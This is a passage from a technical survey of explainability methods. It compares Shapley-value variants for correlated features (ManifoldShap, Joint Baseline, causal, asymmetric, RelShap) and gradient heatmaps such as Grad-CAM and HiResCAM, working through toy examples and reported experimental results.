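|---|---|---|
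| Marginal, additive model | +6 | +3 |
| Marginal, model that returns 0 for the impossible combination | −1.5 | +10.5 |
| Conditional, either model | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| ManifoldShap, either model | +7.5 | +1.5 |

ManifoldShap excludes the impossible combination, but it does not account for how common each combination in $Z$ is. With "no missed payment" known, it draws credit use from all applicants and gets an average score of 54, like the marginal rule. The conditional average is 57.7, because people who pay on time mostly have low credit use.

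Efficiency holds if the reference value is the average output inside $Z$. The unused-feature axiom is guaranteed only if $Z$ is a box, with a separate range for each feature covering all its values. A box around correlated data includes the empty corners that the method was meant to exclude. Taufiq and colleagues defend the loss of the axiom by multiplying the model by a function that is 1 inside $Z$ and 0 outside. The product agrees with the model throughout $Z$ but may depend on a feature the model ignores, so they argue that giving that feature zero credit would be misleading. This is the usual argument for the on-manifold requirement, applied to a set thicker than the manifold.

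They also prove that no rule that averages the model's output only over inputs in $Z$ stays closer to the original intervention than ManifoldShap does. Closeness here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The theorem doesn't single out ManifoldShap, though, because any rule that leaves the original probability inside $Z$ in place and moves the rest anywhere into $Z$ has the same distance.

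### Tests of ManifoldShap

Taufiq et al. and Yeh et al. both show that changing a model only where data are rare or absent can substantially alter its explanation while its outputs on ordinary records stay almost the same. Their experiments measure how much each value function limits this effect.

In the earlier test with two features correlated at 0.85, ManifoldShap ranked the unused $x_2$ first for 4% of inputs under the original model and about 10% under the altered one. It did far better than the conditional rule on the original model and than the interventional rule on the altered one.

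A larger test used 100, 200 and 500 features, with each pair correlated at 0.9. The model again equalled $x_1$ except in a region where inputs rarely fall. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for more than 80% of inputs at every size, while marginal values ranked $x_2$ first for more than 90%. Conditional values ranked $x_1$ first for fewer than half, a share that fell as the number of features grew, as expected of a rule that splits credit among copies.

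Two tests used real data, one from COMPAS on 6,172 defendants and one on crime in United States communities. On realistic records, the COMPAS classifier used only the defendant's race, and the communities classifier used only the white share of the population. Each dataset also contained two artificial columns correlated with this race feature. ManifoldShap ranked the race feature first for most of the 500 records explained and never ranked an artificial column first. The marginal, conditional and density-weighted rules all ranked an artificial column first more often than the race feature.

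These comparisons used the marginal explanation of the unaltered model as the standard, which conditional values could not have matched. The results therefore show that ManifoldShap stays near the marginal answer when the model changes off the data manifold, which is useful to someone who already wants that answer. Taufiq and colleagues also explained hand-written functions, so the tests don't show how trained models behave between data points.

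The ManifoldShap paper's own results show a more serious limitation. When the region held about 99% of the data and the correlation was 0.99, ManifoldShap credited the unused feature much as the conditional rule did. This is because such a region is a thin strip, so $\varepsilon$ in the band calculation is small. In another test, with data along a noisy sine curve, the unused feature's credit moved away from zero once the region shrank to 80% of the data. ManifoldShap differs most from conditional values when the data fill a good part of the space, which is also when the choice of rule matters less.

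### Weighting the output by the data density

Joint Baseline Shapley, from Yeh and colleagues, keeps the unrealistic inputs and reduces their weight. It fills in missing features from a baseline $x'$ and multiplies the model's output by the data density $p$ at the resulting input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Shapley's axioms say how to divide a game once $v$ is given. Yeh and colleagues instead state axioms for $v$ itself:

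- Linearity: $v$ is linear in the model and in the density.
- Symmetry: if the model, the density, the input and the baseline are all symmetric in two features, adding either feature to a coalition gives the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that affects neither the model nor the density changes no value.
- Null: the value of the empty coalition depends only on the output and the density at the baseline.
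- Set relevance: $v(S)$ depends only on the model and the density at inputs that contain the known entries $x_S$.
- Robustness: if $|f_1-f_2|\,p$ is at most $\delta$ everywhere, no coalition's value differs between the two models by more than a constant times $\delta$.
- Efficiency: $v(N)-v(\varnothing)=f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$.

Only the formula above satisfies all the axioms. By set relevance, fixing the features in $S$ at $x_S$ inside both functions doesn't change $v(S)$. The new functions no longer depend on those features, so by the dummy axiom their $v(S)$ equals their $v(\varnothing)$. By the null axiom, this value depends only on the output and the density at $(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$. Linearity and robustness imply that it is a multiple of their product, and efficiency sets the multiple to 1. Yeh and colleagues say the efficiency axiom is not needed for uniqueness, but doubling every value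 would still satisfy all the other axioms.

The argument depends mostly on the robustness axiom, which requires the model's influence on a coalition's value to fade where data are rare. Conditional values violate this axiom because they divide by the density of the known entries. If an applicant's income is very unusual, every record with that income is rare, but the conditional average still gives those records full weight.

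The cost is that the credits no longer add up to a difference in the model's output. In the scoring example, use probabilities in place of densities, with 40% of applicants having both a job and a home, 40% neither, and 10% each of the others. With "neither" as the baseline, the four coalition values are

$$40\times0.4=16,\quad 60\times0.1=6,\quad 50\times0.1=5,\quad 90\times0.4=36.$$

The job gets 10.5 and the home 9.5. These sum to 20, although the applicant's score is 50 points above the baseline score.

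The problem is clearer with a model that ignores both features and gives everyone 50 points. For an applicant who has only a job, the value falls from $50\times0.4=20$ to $50\times0.1=5$, so the job gets −15 purely because having only a job is rarer than having neither. Adding a constant to every score can therefore change the credits, which is awkward for a bank because the choice to start its scale at 0 or 300 is arbitrary.

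In an example from Taufiq and colleagues, two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model is $\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, so the product of the model and the density depends only on $x_2$. A version of Joint Baseline Shapley that averages over many baselines therefore gives $x_1$ zero credit for every input, although it is the only feature the model uses. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for more than 98% of inputs.

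Yeh and colleagues have a reasonable interpretation of the product. If the model returns the true probability of a label given the input, multiplying it by the input's density gives the joint density of the label and the input. The credits show which features make this combination of input and label typical. That may interest someone studying the data and the model together, but it doesn't explain the score, which is what a rejected applicant asked about.

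The method is undefined when two features are exact copies, because data on a line have no density in the plane. Suppose we instead spread the data evenly over a thin band of density $h$ and use the baseline (1/2, 1/2). Both single-feature coalitions then fall outside the band and have the value 0, so each feature gets $h/4$ under every model that agrees on the diagonal. These shares are equal, as under the conditional rule, but they grow without limit as the band narrows.

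On census data, Yeh and colleagues compared two income classifiers that made the same prediction for over 99% of test records. The average credit for sex fell sharply from one classifier to the other under the baseline and marginal rules, and by more than half under two estimators of conditional values. It fell only slightly under Joint Baseline Shapley. But for one of the conditional estimators, the surrogate, they compared two surrogates rather than two classifiers, so that result is about the estimator, not conditional values themselves.

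They also explained a network trained on 50 classes of ImageNet. For 50 images, they removed pixels in order of credit and recorded how fast two quantities fell. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall.

| Method | Area for output times density | Area for output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.27 | 0.504 |
| Conditional (surrogate) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

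Joint Baseline Shapley was best at finding pixels that lower the product, and Baseline Shapley was best at finding pixels that lower the output. Each was best on the quantity it divides, so the table doesn't show which quantity is better to divide. The clearer advantage was in preparation time, since training the density estimator took 74 seconds and training the surrogate took 2,976. Explaining one image then took about half an hour with any of the three methods.

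### Using a causal graph

Neither a region nor a density says why two features vary together. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the reason to divide the credit. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big].$$

Janzing and colleagues write the same formula but intervene only on the model's input fields. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so setting one also changes whatever it causes. They split a feature's credit into a direct effect, from putting its value into the model, and an indirect effect, from the changes it causes in features that are still unknown. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

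Their example is a model of bicycle rentals whose predictions depend on the temperature but not on the season. Suppose the yearly average is 10 °C, with winter days averaging 2 °C and autumn days 12 °C, and the model predicts 10 more rentals for every degree above the yearly average. On a 13 °C day, it predicts 30 more rentals than average in either season.

| Rule | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
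|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Causal | −40 | +70 | +10 | +20 |
| Asymmetric, season first | −80 | +110 | +20 | +10 |

The marginal rule gives both days the same explanation. The causal rule's explanation reflects that 13 °C is warm for winter, which most people would want it to include. Conditional values would match the causal row here, because the season causes the temperature. They differ when two features share a cause. If a genetic trait raises the risk of both obesity and sleep apnoea, changing one condition does not change the other. For a model that uses only sleep apnoea, causal values therefore give obesity no credit, while conditional values still give it some.

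In the two-copies example, suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$. Setting $x_1=1$ makes both features 1, while setting $x_2=1$ leaves $x_1$ uniformly distributed. For the model that outputs $x_1$, the value is 1 when only $x_1$ is set and 1/2 when only $x_2$ is set, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. For the model that outputs $x_2$, both values are 1, so each feature gets 1/4.

Causal Shapley values break the on-manifold requirement, since the two models agree on the data but get different credits. They also break the unused-feature axiom, since $x_1$ gets credit under a model that doesn't use it. A causal graph gives a reason for crediting $x_1$, because $x_1$ affects the output through $x_2$. It doesn't help with the on-manifold requirement, because setting $x_2$ alone still creates off-manifold pairs such as (0.3, 1).

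Frye and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function and change the average over orders. Each order $\pi$ gets a weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights sum to 1:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\big].$$

Any such weights satisfy efficiency, linearity and the unused-feature axiom for the game, but only equal weights always satisfy symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is a poor requirement for redundant features. If one feature causes and determines another, we may want the cause to get all the credit. They therefore allow only orders in which known causes come before their effects. Putting effects first instead favours immediate causes.

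If $x_1$ comes first, it gets 1/2 and its copy $x_2$ gets 0 under every model that agrees on the data. This satisfies the on-manifold requirement and efficiency. But for the model $x_2$, all the credit goes to $x_1$, which the model doesn't use. This violates the unused-feature axiom more severely than the conditional rule, which splits the credit evenly.

The method needs only partial causal knowledge. For the census model, Frye and colleagues required age, sex, native country and race to come before the eight other features, which leaves one in 495 possible orders. Sex received fairly little credit under the ordinary conditional rule and the most under the asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. They attribute about 3% of the model's accuracy to sex. A regulator who asks how much a person's sex ultimately matters to predictions would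 find this more useful than an even split, if the assumed order is right.

Heskes and colleagues object that these credits can change even when the data don't. Consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If we declare that the first feature precedes the second but has no causal effect on it, the credits become 0 and 1/2, whereas causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues accept, however, that people explaining a chain of events may prefer to credit the root cause, and they show how to combine causal Shapley values with restricted orders.

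Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize both methods in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. They argue that if a cause must always come first, it never gets credit for what it adds once its effect is known. They also argue that the unrestricted causal rule is incoherent when it sets an effect to its observed value but leaves its cause random, since the cause partly produced that value. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, credits the arrows of the graph and intervenes on one arrow at a time. It gives zero to a feature with no influence beyond what its causes pass on. In the two-copies example, this property and efficiency together would give $x_1$ the full 1/2 under every model. DAG-SHAP still requires someone to supply the graph.

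### Rules from the database

For tables, the relevant knowledge is sometimes already written down as functional dependencies, which are rules that the value of one column determines the value of another. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, August 2026) uses these rules. Its example is a loan table in which age determines life stage. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP combines the age 35 with the life stage "older" from someone else's record, and life stage gets the largest credit, +0.23. RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever the age is 35. Life stage then gets exactly zero credit, and age gets the most.

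In a controlled test, the model depended only on whether age exceeded 50, except for impossible combinations, where it added an arbitrary amount. Lee and colleagues counted how many coalitions led each method to an impossible combination:

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

RelShap always ranked age first, while the other three often ranked life stage first. RelShap was guaranteed to succeed, because the test penalised only violations of a rule that it enforces. The figures for ManifoldShap and Conditional SHAP are more informative, since even with two features, a learned region or distribution let through about one impossible case in twenty. On real datasets, 64% to 74% of the coalitions that standard estimators used broke at least one functional dependency.

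RelShap handles exact rules between features well but ignores weaker dependence. When two columns are copies, each determines the other, so RelShap gives 1/4 to each, as the conditional rule does. It treats two features with a correlation of 0.99 but no exact rule between them as the marginal rule does.

An optional mode also looks up source records. Only one applicant in the loan table is 35, so that age determines the applicant's employment and total spending. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with unique values in the diabetes data. Adding a second 35-year-old applicant to the table could change the explanation even if the model stayed the same.

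### The methods side by side

The table gives the credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at (1, 1). The causal and asymmetric rows apply when $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and the ManifoldShap row applies when the band has $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

| Method | Extra information | Model $x_1$ | Model $x_2$ | Requirements given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | On-manifold |
| Conditional | Conditional distributions | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | Unused feature |
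| ManifoldShap | Region | (1+ε)/4, (1−ε)/4 | (1−ε)/4, (1+ε)/4 | On-manifold and unused feature, each in part |
| Joint Baseline | Density | h/4, h/4 | h/4, h/4 | Efficiency and unused feature |
| Causal | Causal graph | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | On-manifold and unused feature |
| Asymmetric | Causal order | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | Unused feature, and symmetry |
| RelShap | Exact rules | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | Unused feature |

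### Estimating the region, the density or the graph

Everything in the second column of the table except "None" has to come from somewhere, and mistakes in it become mistakes in the credits.

ManifoldShap is the most tolerant, because it only needs to know on which side of a boundary an input lies. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with 50 correlated features by stopping the training of a density model at different points. They recorded how often each method ranked the right feature first:

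| Squared error of the density estimate | ManifoldShap | Joint Baseline, many baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 395.1 | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| 220.0 | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| 63.7 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 0 (exact density) | 81.0% | 13.1% |

ManifoldShap barely changed. Joint Baseline Shapley did badly even with the exact density, so most of its errors here come from explaining the product of the model's output and the density rather than the model itself.

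Someone must still decide how much of the data the region should contain, because a region that is too large lets arbitrary outputs back in and one that is too small excludes real people. Taufiq and colleagues suggest the smallest region that holds a chosen share, such as 99.9%, and estimate it with an autoencoder or by smoothing the data. The squared error of the smoothed estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ records and $d$ features. Halving the squared error takes about three times as many records with two features and more than 11,000 times as many with 50.

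Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to tell real records from spliced ones. Outputs near 0 or 1 would imply extreme densities, so they limit the output to between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimated ratio of real to spliced density can therefore vary by a factor of at most about 9,800, however implausible an input is.

More records don't identify the causal graph, because different graphs can produce the same distribution of features. Heskes and colleagues construct four such graphs and show that the credits can differ between them. For the model $x_2$ in the two-copies example, each feature gets 1/4 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or a third quantity causes both, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1/2. A bank that stored one credit-bureau score twice knows that the score produced both columns, so its causal values equal the marginal ones. Income and debts can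 each affect the other, so the bank would have to guess the graph for them.

Functional dependencies are easier to check, but RelShap also searches for them in the data, and a small table can contain some by chance. Lee and colleagues ask users to inspect the list and warn that false rules would carry over into the explanations. A bank's database administrator could check the list in an afternoon. Pixels in photographs have no such list of rules and no obvious causal order, so someone must learn a region or a density from the images instead.

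## Grad-CAM and gradient heatmaps for images

The Shapley methods in the previous sections fill in missing features and run the model on the result. Grad-CAM, one of the most common ways to explain an image classifier, instead runs the network on the unaltered photograph and builds a heatmap from the network's activations and gradients. It doesn't require learning a region, a density or a causal graph. But a gradient describes how an output would respond to a small change in any direction, and for photographs almost every direction leads away from the data manifold.

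People also judge heatmaps by eye, which they rarely do with a column of credits. A heatmap is readable if a person can recognise the object or its parts in it, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. A heatmap can have either property without the other. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give the example of a network that identifies a boat by the water, in which case the heatmap should highlight the water.

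### How Grad-CAM builds a heatmap

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs, and its responses at all positions form an activation map. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier layers, so they respond to larger patterns, such as an ear or a wheel, at a coarser resolution. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because it combines the most complex patterns with information about where they occur. In VGG-16, an older standard network, this layer has 512 maps, each with 14 × 14 locations.

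Let $A^j_p$ be the activation of map $j$ at location $p$, let $Z$ be the number of locations, and let $y$ be the network's score for a class such as "dog", before it converts scores to probabilities. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph, then compute the gradient $\partial y/\partial A^j_p$ for every map and location with a backward pass.
2. Average the gradients of each map over its locations, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha_j=\frac1Z\sum_p \partial y/\partial A^j_p$.
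3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves $L_p=\max\big(0,\sum_j\alpha_jA^j_p\big)$.
5. Enlarge this small grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between its values, and lay it over the photograph as colours.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those locations probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

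The averaging in step 2 comes from an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM). CAM requires a network that reduces each final map to its average and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Every location in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the method to networks in which the gradient varies across locations.

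"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tested whether the heatmaps find objects by drawing a box around the largest bright region. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the label or the box was wrong for 56.5% of photographs with Grad-CAM, compared with 61.1% when the box came from the gradient with respect to the pixels. Both figures include the 30.4% of photographs that the network mislabelled. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM locates objects, but it can't show whether the network used the object to choose the label.

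### What averaging removes

A map with four locations might have gradients of 4, −4, 0 and 0. This can happen when a pattern counts for a class in one place and against it in another, as blue might for "sky" at the top and bottom of a picture. Grad-CAM weights the map by its average gradient, which is zero, so the map adds nothing to the heatmap. But if the score is linear in the activations, and the activations are 3, 1, 0 and 2, the map contributes $4\times3-4\times1=8$ points to the score.

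Averaging the gradients can also highlight a location that has no effect on the score. Suppose the gradients are 4, 0, 0, 0 and the activations are 1, 0, 0, 5. The weight is the average gradient, 1, so the heatmap is 1, 0, 0, 5. It is brightest at the fourth location, even though changing the activation there would not change the score.

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed, omits the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

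$$H_p=\sum_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^j_p}\,A^j_p .$$

The first example now gives 12, −4, 0, 0, and the second gives 4, 0, 0, 0. If the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. The values $H_p$ therefore sum to the score minus the constant, which is efficiency with all activations at zero as the reference. For one map with gradients $g_p$, the sum splits into

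$$\sum_p g_pA_p=Z\,\bar g\,\bar A+Z\,\mathrm{cov}(g,A),$$

where the bars are averages over locations and the covariance measures whether the activation is high where the gradient is high. Grad-CAM's values sum to the first term only. In the "sky" example, the first term is zero and the covariance term is the entire 8.

The guarantee covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer of ordinary ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets, because these networks average their final maps before the last layer, as CAM requires. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The guarantee also concerns locations in the final maps, and in a deep network an activation there can depend on pixels far outside the patch that the enlarged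 heatmap colours.

To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to skip the averaging and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. The mean distance between a Grad-CAM heatmap and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across classes. For HiResCAM the distance had to be zero, because they define those locations with the same product that defines HiResCAM.

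Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped slightly more than HiResCAM's with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet). Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps, and for most classes they more often judged the Grad-CAM version bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. So for these networks, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were easier to read even though they were less faithful. Draelos and Carin therefore reject overlap with the object as a measure of correctness. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall, suggesting that the network used those areas to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

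### Two locations that are always equally active

The two-copies example has a counterpart inside a network. Suppose a map has two locations $p$ and $q$ that are equally active in every photograph, and the score is $aA_p+(1-a)A_q$. The score is the same for every $a$, so no photograph can reveal $a$. The gradients are $a$ and $1-a$, and their average is always 1/2. When both activations are 1, the two methods give:

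| $a$ | Score | Grad-CAM at $p$, $q$ | HiResCAM at $p$, $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A_p$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.5A_p+0.5A_q$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0 | $A_q$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | $3A_p-2A_q$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, −2 |

Grad-CAM gives twice the conditional Shapley values from the two-copies example, and HiResCAM gives twice the marginal ones. The values double because the reference here is an activation of zero rather than the mean of 1/2. HiResCAM's heatmap correctly reflects the network's formula, but retraining the network could change that heatmap without changing any score. Grad-CAM's heatmap would stay the same because averaging the gradients happens to remove exactly the part that the data don't determine.

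This agreement depends on the two activations being equal. If instead $A_r=2A_p$ in every photograph, then $A_p-A_r/2$ is always zero, and adding $c\,(A_p-A_r/2)$ to the score changes no output. But the added term changes the gradients by $c$ and $-c/2$, which raises their average by $c/4$. For the score $A_p$, the weight is 1/2, so when $A_p=1$ the heatmap is 0.5 at $p$ and 1 at $r$. With $c=-2$, the score becomes $A_r-A_p$, which still equals $A_p$ in every photograph, but the gradients are now −1 and 1, so the weight is zero and the heatmap is blank. Grad-CAM therefore doesn't meet the on-manifold requirement in general.

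Grad-CAM is unaffected by any change to the gradients that sums to zero within a map, while the data are consistent with any change normal to the manifold of activations. These are the same changes when the two locations have equal activations, but not when $A_r=2A_p$. In the "sky" example, the two activations may well vary independently. The data would then determine both gradients, but Grad-CAM would still discard their separate values.

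Networks that average their final maps avoid the first ambiguity because they must weight all locations in a map equally, which gives $a=1/2$. Ambiguity between two whole maps that are always identical is also harmless. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both add the two maps' contributions at each location, so the heatmap is the same however the network divides the weight between them.

### The part of an input gradient that data leave free

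Heatmaps can also come from the gradient with respect to the pixels. These heatmaps have full resolution, but for ordinary networks they often look like random speckle. The manifold hypothesis may explain why. If images with $d$ pixel values lie on a $k$-dimensional manifold, they determine only the part of the gradient tangent to the manifold. The normal part, which covers the other $d-k$ dimensions, can therefore take any value after training without changing the loss on any image.

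In the two-copies example, gradient descent never changed the starting difference between the weights. A deep network is more complicated, but its training images also contain nothing to correct the normal part.

If the gradient pointed in a random direction, its tangent part would be about $\sqrt{k/d}$ times as long as the whole gradient. With the upper estimate of $k = 43$ for ImageNet, this ratio is 1.7%, so a heatmap of the gradient would show almost only the normal part.

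Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space removes its normal component, so all models that agree on the data get the same heatmap. But the projection also hides how the classifier would respond to changes off the data manifold, such as those caused by a faulty camera sensor.

### Tests of tangent alignment

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the hypothesis that an attribution is more readable the closer it lies to the tangent space. For this they needed images whose manifold they knew, and they made them with autoencoders in two ways:

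- For handwritten digits, they trained a variational autoencoder, discarded the original images, and generated new ones from ten hidden numbers each. A second network supplied the labels. These images, called MNIST32, lie exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent directions.
- For more complex images, where a generator with few hidden numbers would produce poor pictures, they passed the originals through an autoencoder and kept the reconstructions with their original labels. For CIFAR10 this autoencoder had 144 hidden numbers.

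They trained a classifier on each of six datasets: MNIST32, an enlarged copy of it, a set of handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR10, chest X-rays for pneumonia, and photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. For each classifier they computed four attributions: the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. They measured the length of each attribution's tangent part as a fraction of its total length.

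On every dataset, all four attributions were closer to the tangent space than a random vector was, and the raw gradient was always the furthest of the four. On MNIST32, the gradient's average tangent fraction was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for Input × Gradient and about 0.1 for a random vector. The squared lengths of the tangent and normal parts add up to the squared length of the whole vector, so a gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.31 has a normal part 95% as long as the whole.

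The best method depended on the dataset. In a longer preprint with the same title, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found Input × Gradient best on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and SmoothGrad best on the letters and both sets of medical images. They also tracked the raw gradient during training on MNIST32. It began no closer to the tangent space than a random vector, moved towards it quickly, and then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more closely.

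High accuracy doesn't prevent this drift. The preprint contains a theorem that, in any number of dimensions above one, there is a dataset and a classifier with no test errors on it whose gradient is tangent to the manifold at more than 49% of the points and normal to it at more than 49%. The classifier is a two-layer network of unlimited width that separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

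Bordt and colleagues tested whether tangent alignment makes heatmaps more readable by showing people pairs of heatmaps. For digits, participants picked the more structured heatmap, and for CIFAR10, the one that better highlighted the object.

| Pair | Times shown | Chose the less tangent one | Chose the more tangent one | Average tangent fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal part and tangent part, digits | 600 | 0 | 580 | 0 and 1 |
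| Two attributions for the same digit | 600 | 143 | 315 | 0.32 and 0.38 |
| Gradient and Input × Gradient, CIFAR10 | 300 | 36 | 217 | 0.27 and 0.43 |

The one-sided result in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. A tangent direction is a small change that the decoder can make to a digit, so anything projected onto the tangent space consists of strokes and curves. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random tangent vector looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier. The third row is also a problem, because Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the picture, which can make the object visible whatever the gradient is. The second row is the fairest comparison, and there the preference was clear but far from unanimous.

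Bordt and colleagues conclude that tangent alignment is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, and that an attribution must also depend on the model. The claim that alignment is necessary is more debatable, because it assumes that explanations should not depend on how the network responds to impossible images.

### Robust training and readable gradients

Training can also shrink the normal part. Adversarial training repeatedly makes tiny changes to the training images, chosen to cause errors, and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. Bordt and colleagues found that it raised the average tangent fraction on MNIST32 from 0.31 to 0.68, and that the fraction also rose on the three other datasets they tested.

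Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this with a property they call off-manifold robustness. They add random noise to an image, keep only the noise's normal part, and ask how much the output changes compared with its change under the full noise. For small noise of equal strength in all directions, the change in output is the gradient $g$ times the noise $u$, so the ratio of the mean squared changes is

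$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot u_{\text{normal}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot u)^2}=\frac{\lVert g_{\text{normal}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

The ratio on the left is small when the model barely reacts to off-manifold noise, and the ratio on the right is small when its gradient is nearly tangent, so these are the same property. A tangent fraction of 0.31 corresponds to a ratio of 0.90, and a fraction of 0.68 corresponds to a ratio of 0.54. The gradient of a typical adversarially trained network in the MNIST32 test therefore still had more than half of its squared length in normal directions.

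Robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the normal part of the gradient still shrinks more than the tangent part because the penalty acts together with the ordinary training loss. To tell a 3 from an 8, the network must respond to some changes along the manifold, but nothing in the images requires it to respond to changes off the manifold. In the two-copies example, a penalty on the gradient's length would favour the shortest weight vector, with 1/2 on each copy, and the gradient would then point along the diagonal.

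Srinivas and colleagues also asked what gradient the best possible classifier would have. For data on a manifold, this gradient is undefined without a further assumption, because the best classifier depends on how likely an image is under each class, and these probabilities are zero or undefined off the manifold. To define it, they assume that a generative model with random noise produces the images, which gives every image some probability under every class. Wu and Maggioni similarly went beyond the data by assuming that the response depends only on the nearest point of the manifold.

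Under this assumption, the gradient of the best classifier ignores not only off-manifold directions but also irrelevant parts of the image. Suppose the background $b$ has nothing to do with the class and is independent of the object $o$. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class $i$ is

$$\frac{p(o\mid i)\,p(b)}{\sum_j p(o\mid j)\,p(b)}=\frac{p(o\mid i)}{\sum_j p(o\mid j)},$$

so the background cancels and changing it has no effect. Srinivas and colleagues call the part that remains the signal, and they propose that gradients are readable exactly when they lie along it. They admit that not every task allows this separation. In a dataset that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, the background itself helps to identify the class.

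In their experiments, networks trained with adversarial examples, random noise or a penalty on the gradient's length were all more robust off the manifold than along it. Off-manifold robustness also correlated well with readability, which they measured here by how closely the gradients resemble those of a generative model. A generative model's gradients point towards more probable images, so a gradient that follows the data's structure will score well whether or not a person finds it informative. They also report that training can make a network too robust, which affects both its accuracy and the readability of its gradients.

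Robust training changes the model and leaves the explanation method the same. A robust network's gradient is easier to read than an ordinary network's speckled gradient, but each is equally faithful to its own network, so a hospital can't use a robust network's gradient to explain decisions that its ordinary network has already made.

### Integrating along the manifold

Integrated Gradients leaves the manifold because it follows a straight line from a baseline to the photograph. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, learn the data manifold with deep generative models and follow a geodesic on it, meaning a shortest path that stays on the surface. If $\gamma(t)$ is a path from the baseline at $t=0$ to the input at $t=1$, then feature $i$ gets

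$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

By the chain rule, the credits sum to the change in output between the two ends of the path, whichever path is chosen, so efficiency still holds. Zaher and colleagues report that their heatmaps are more intuitive to people and much more resistant to attacks that aim to alter the attribution. These results concern readability and stability, and don't show that the heatmaps are faithful.

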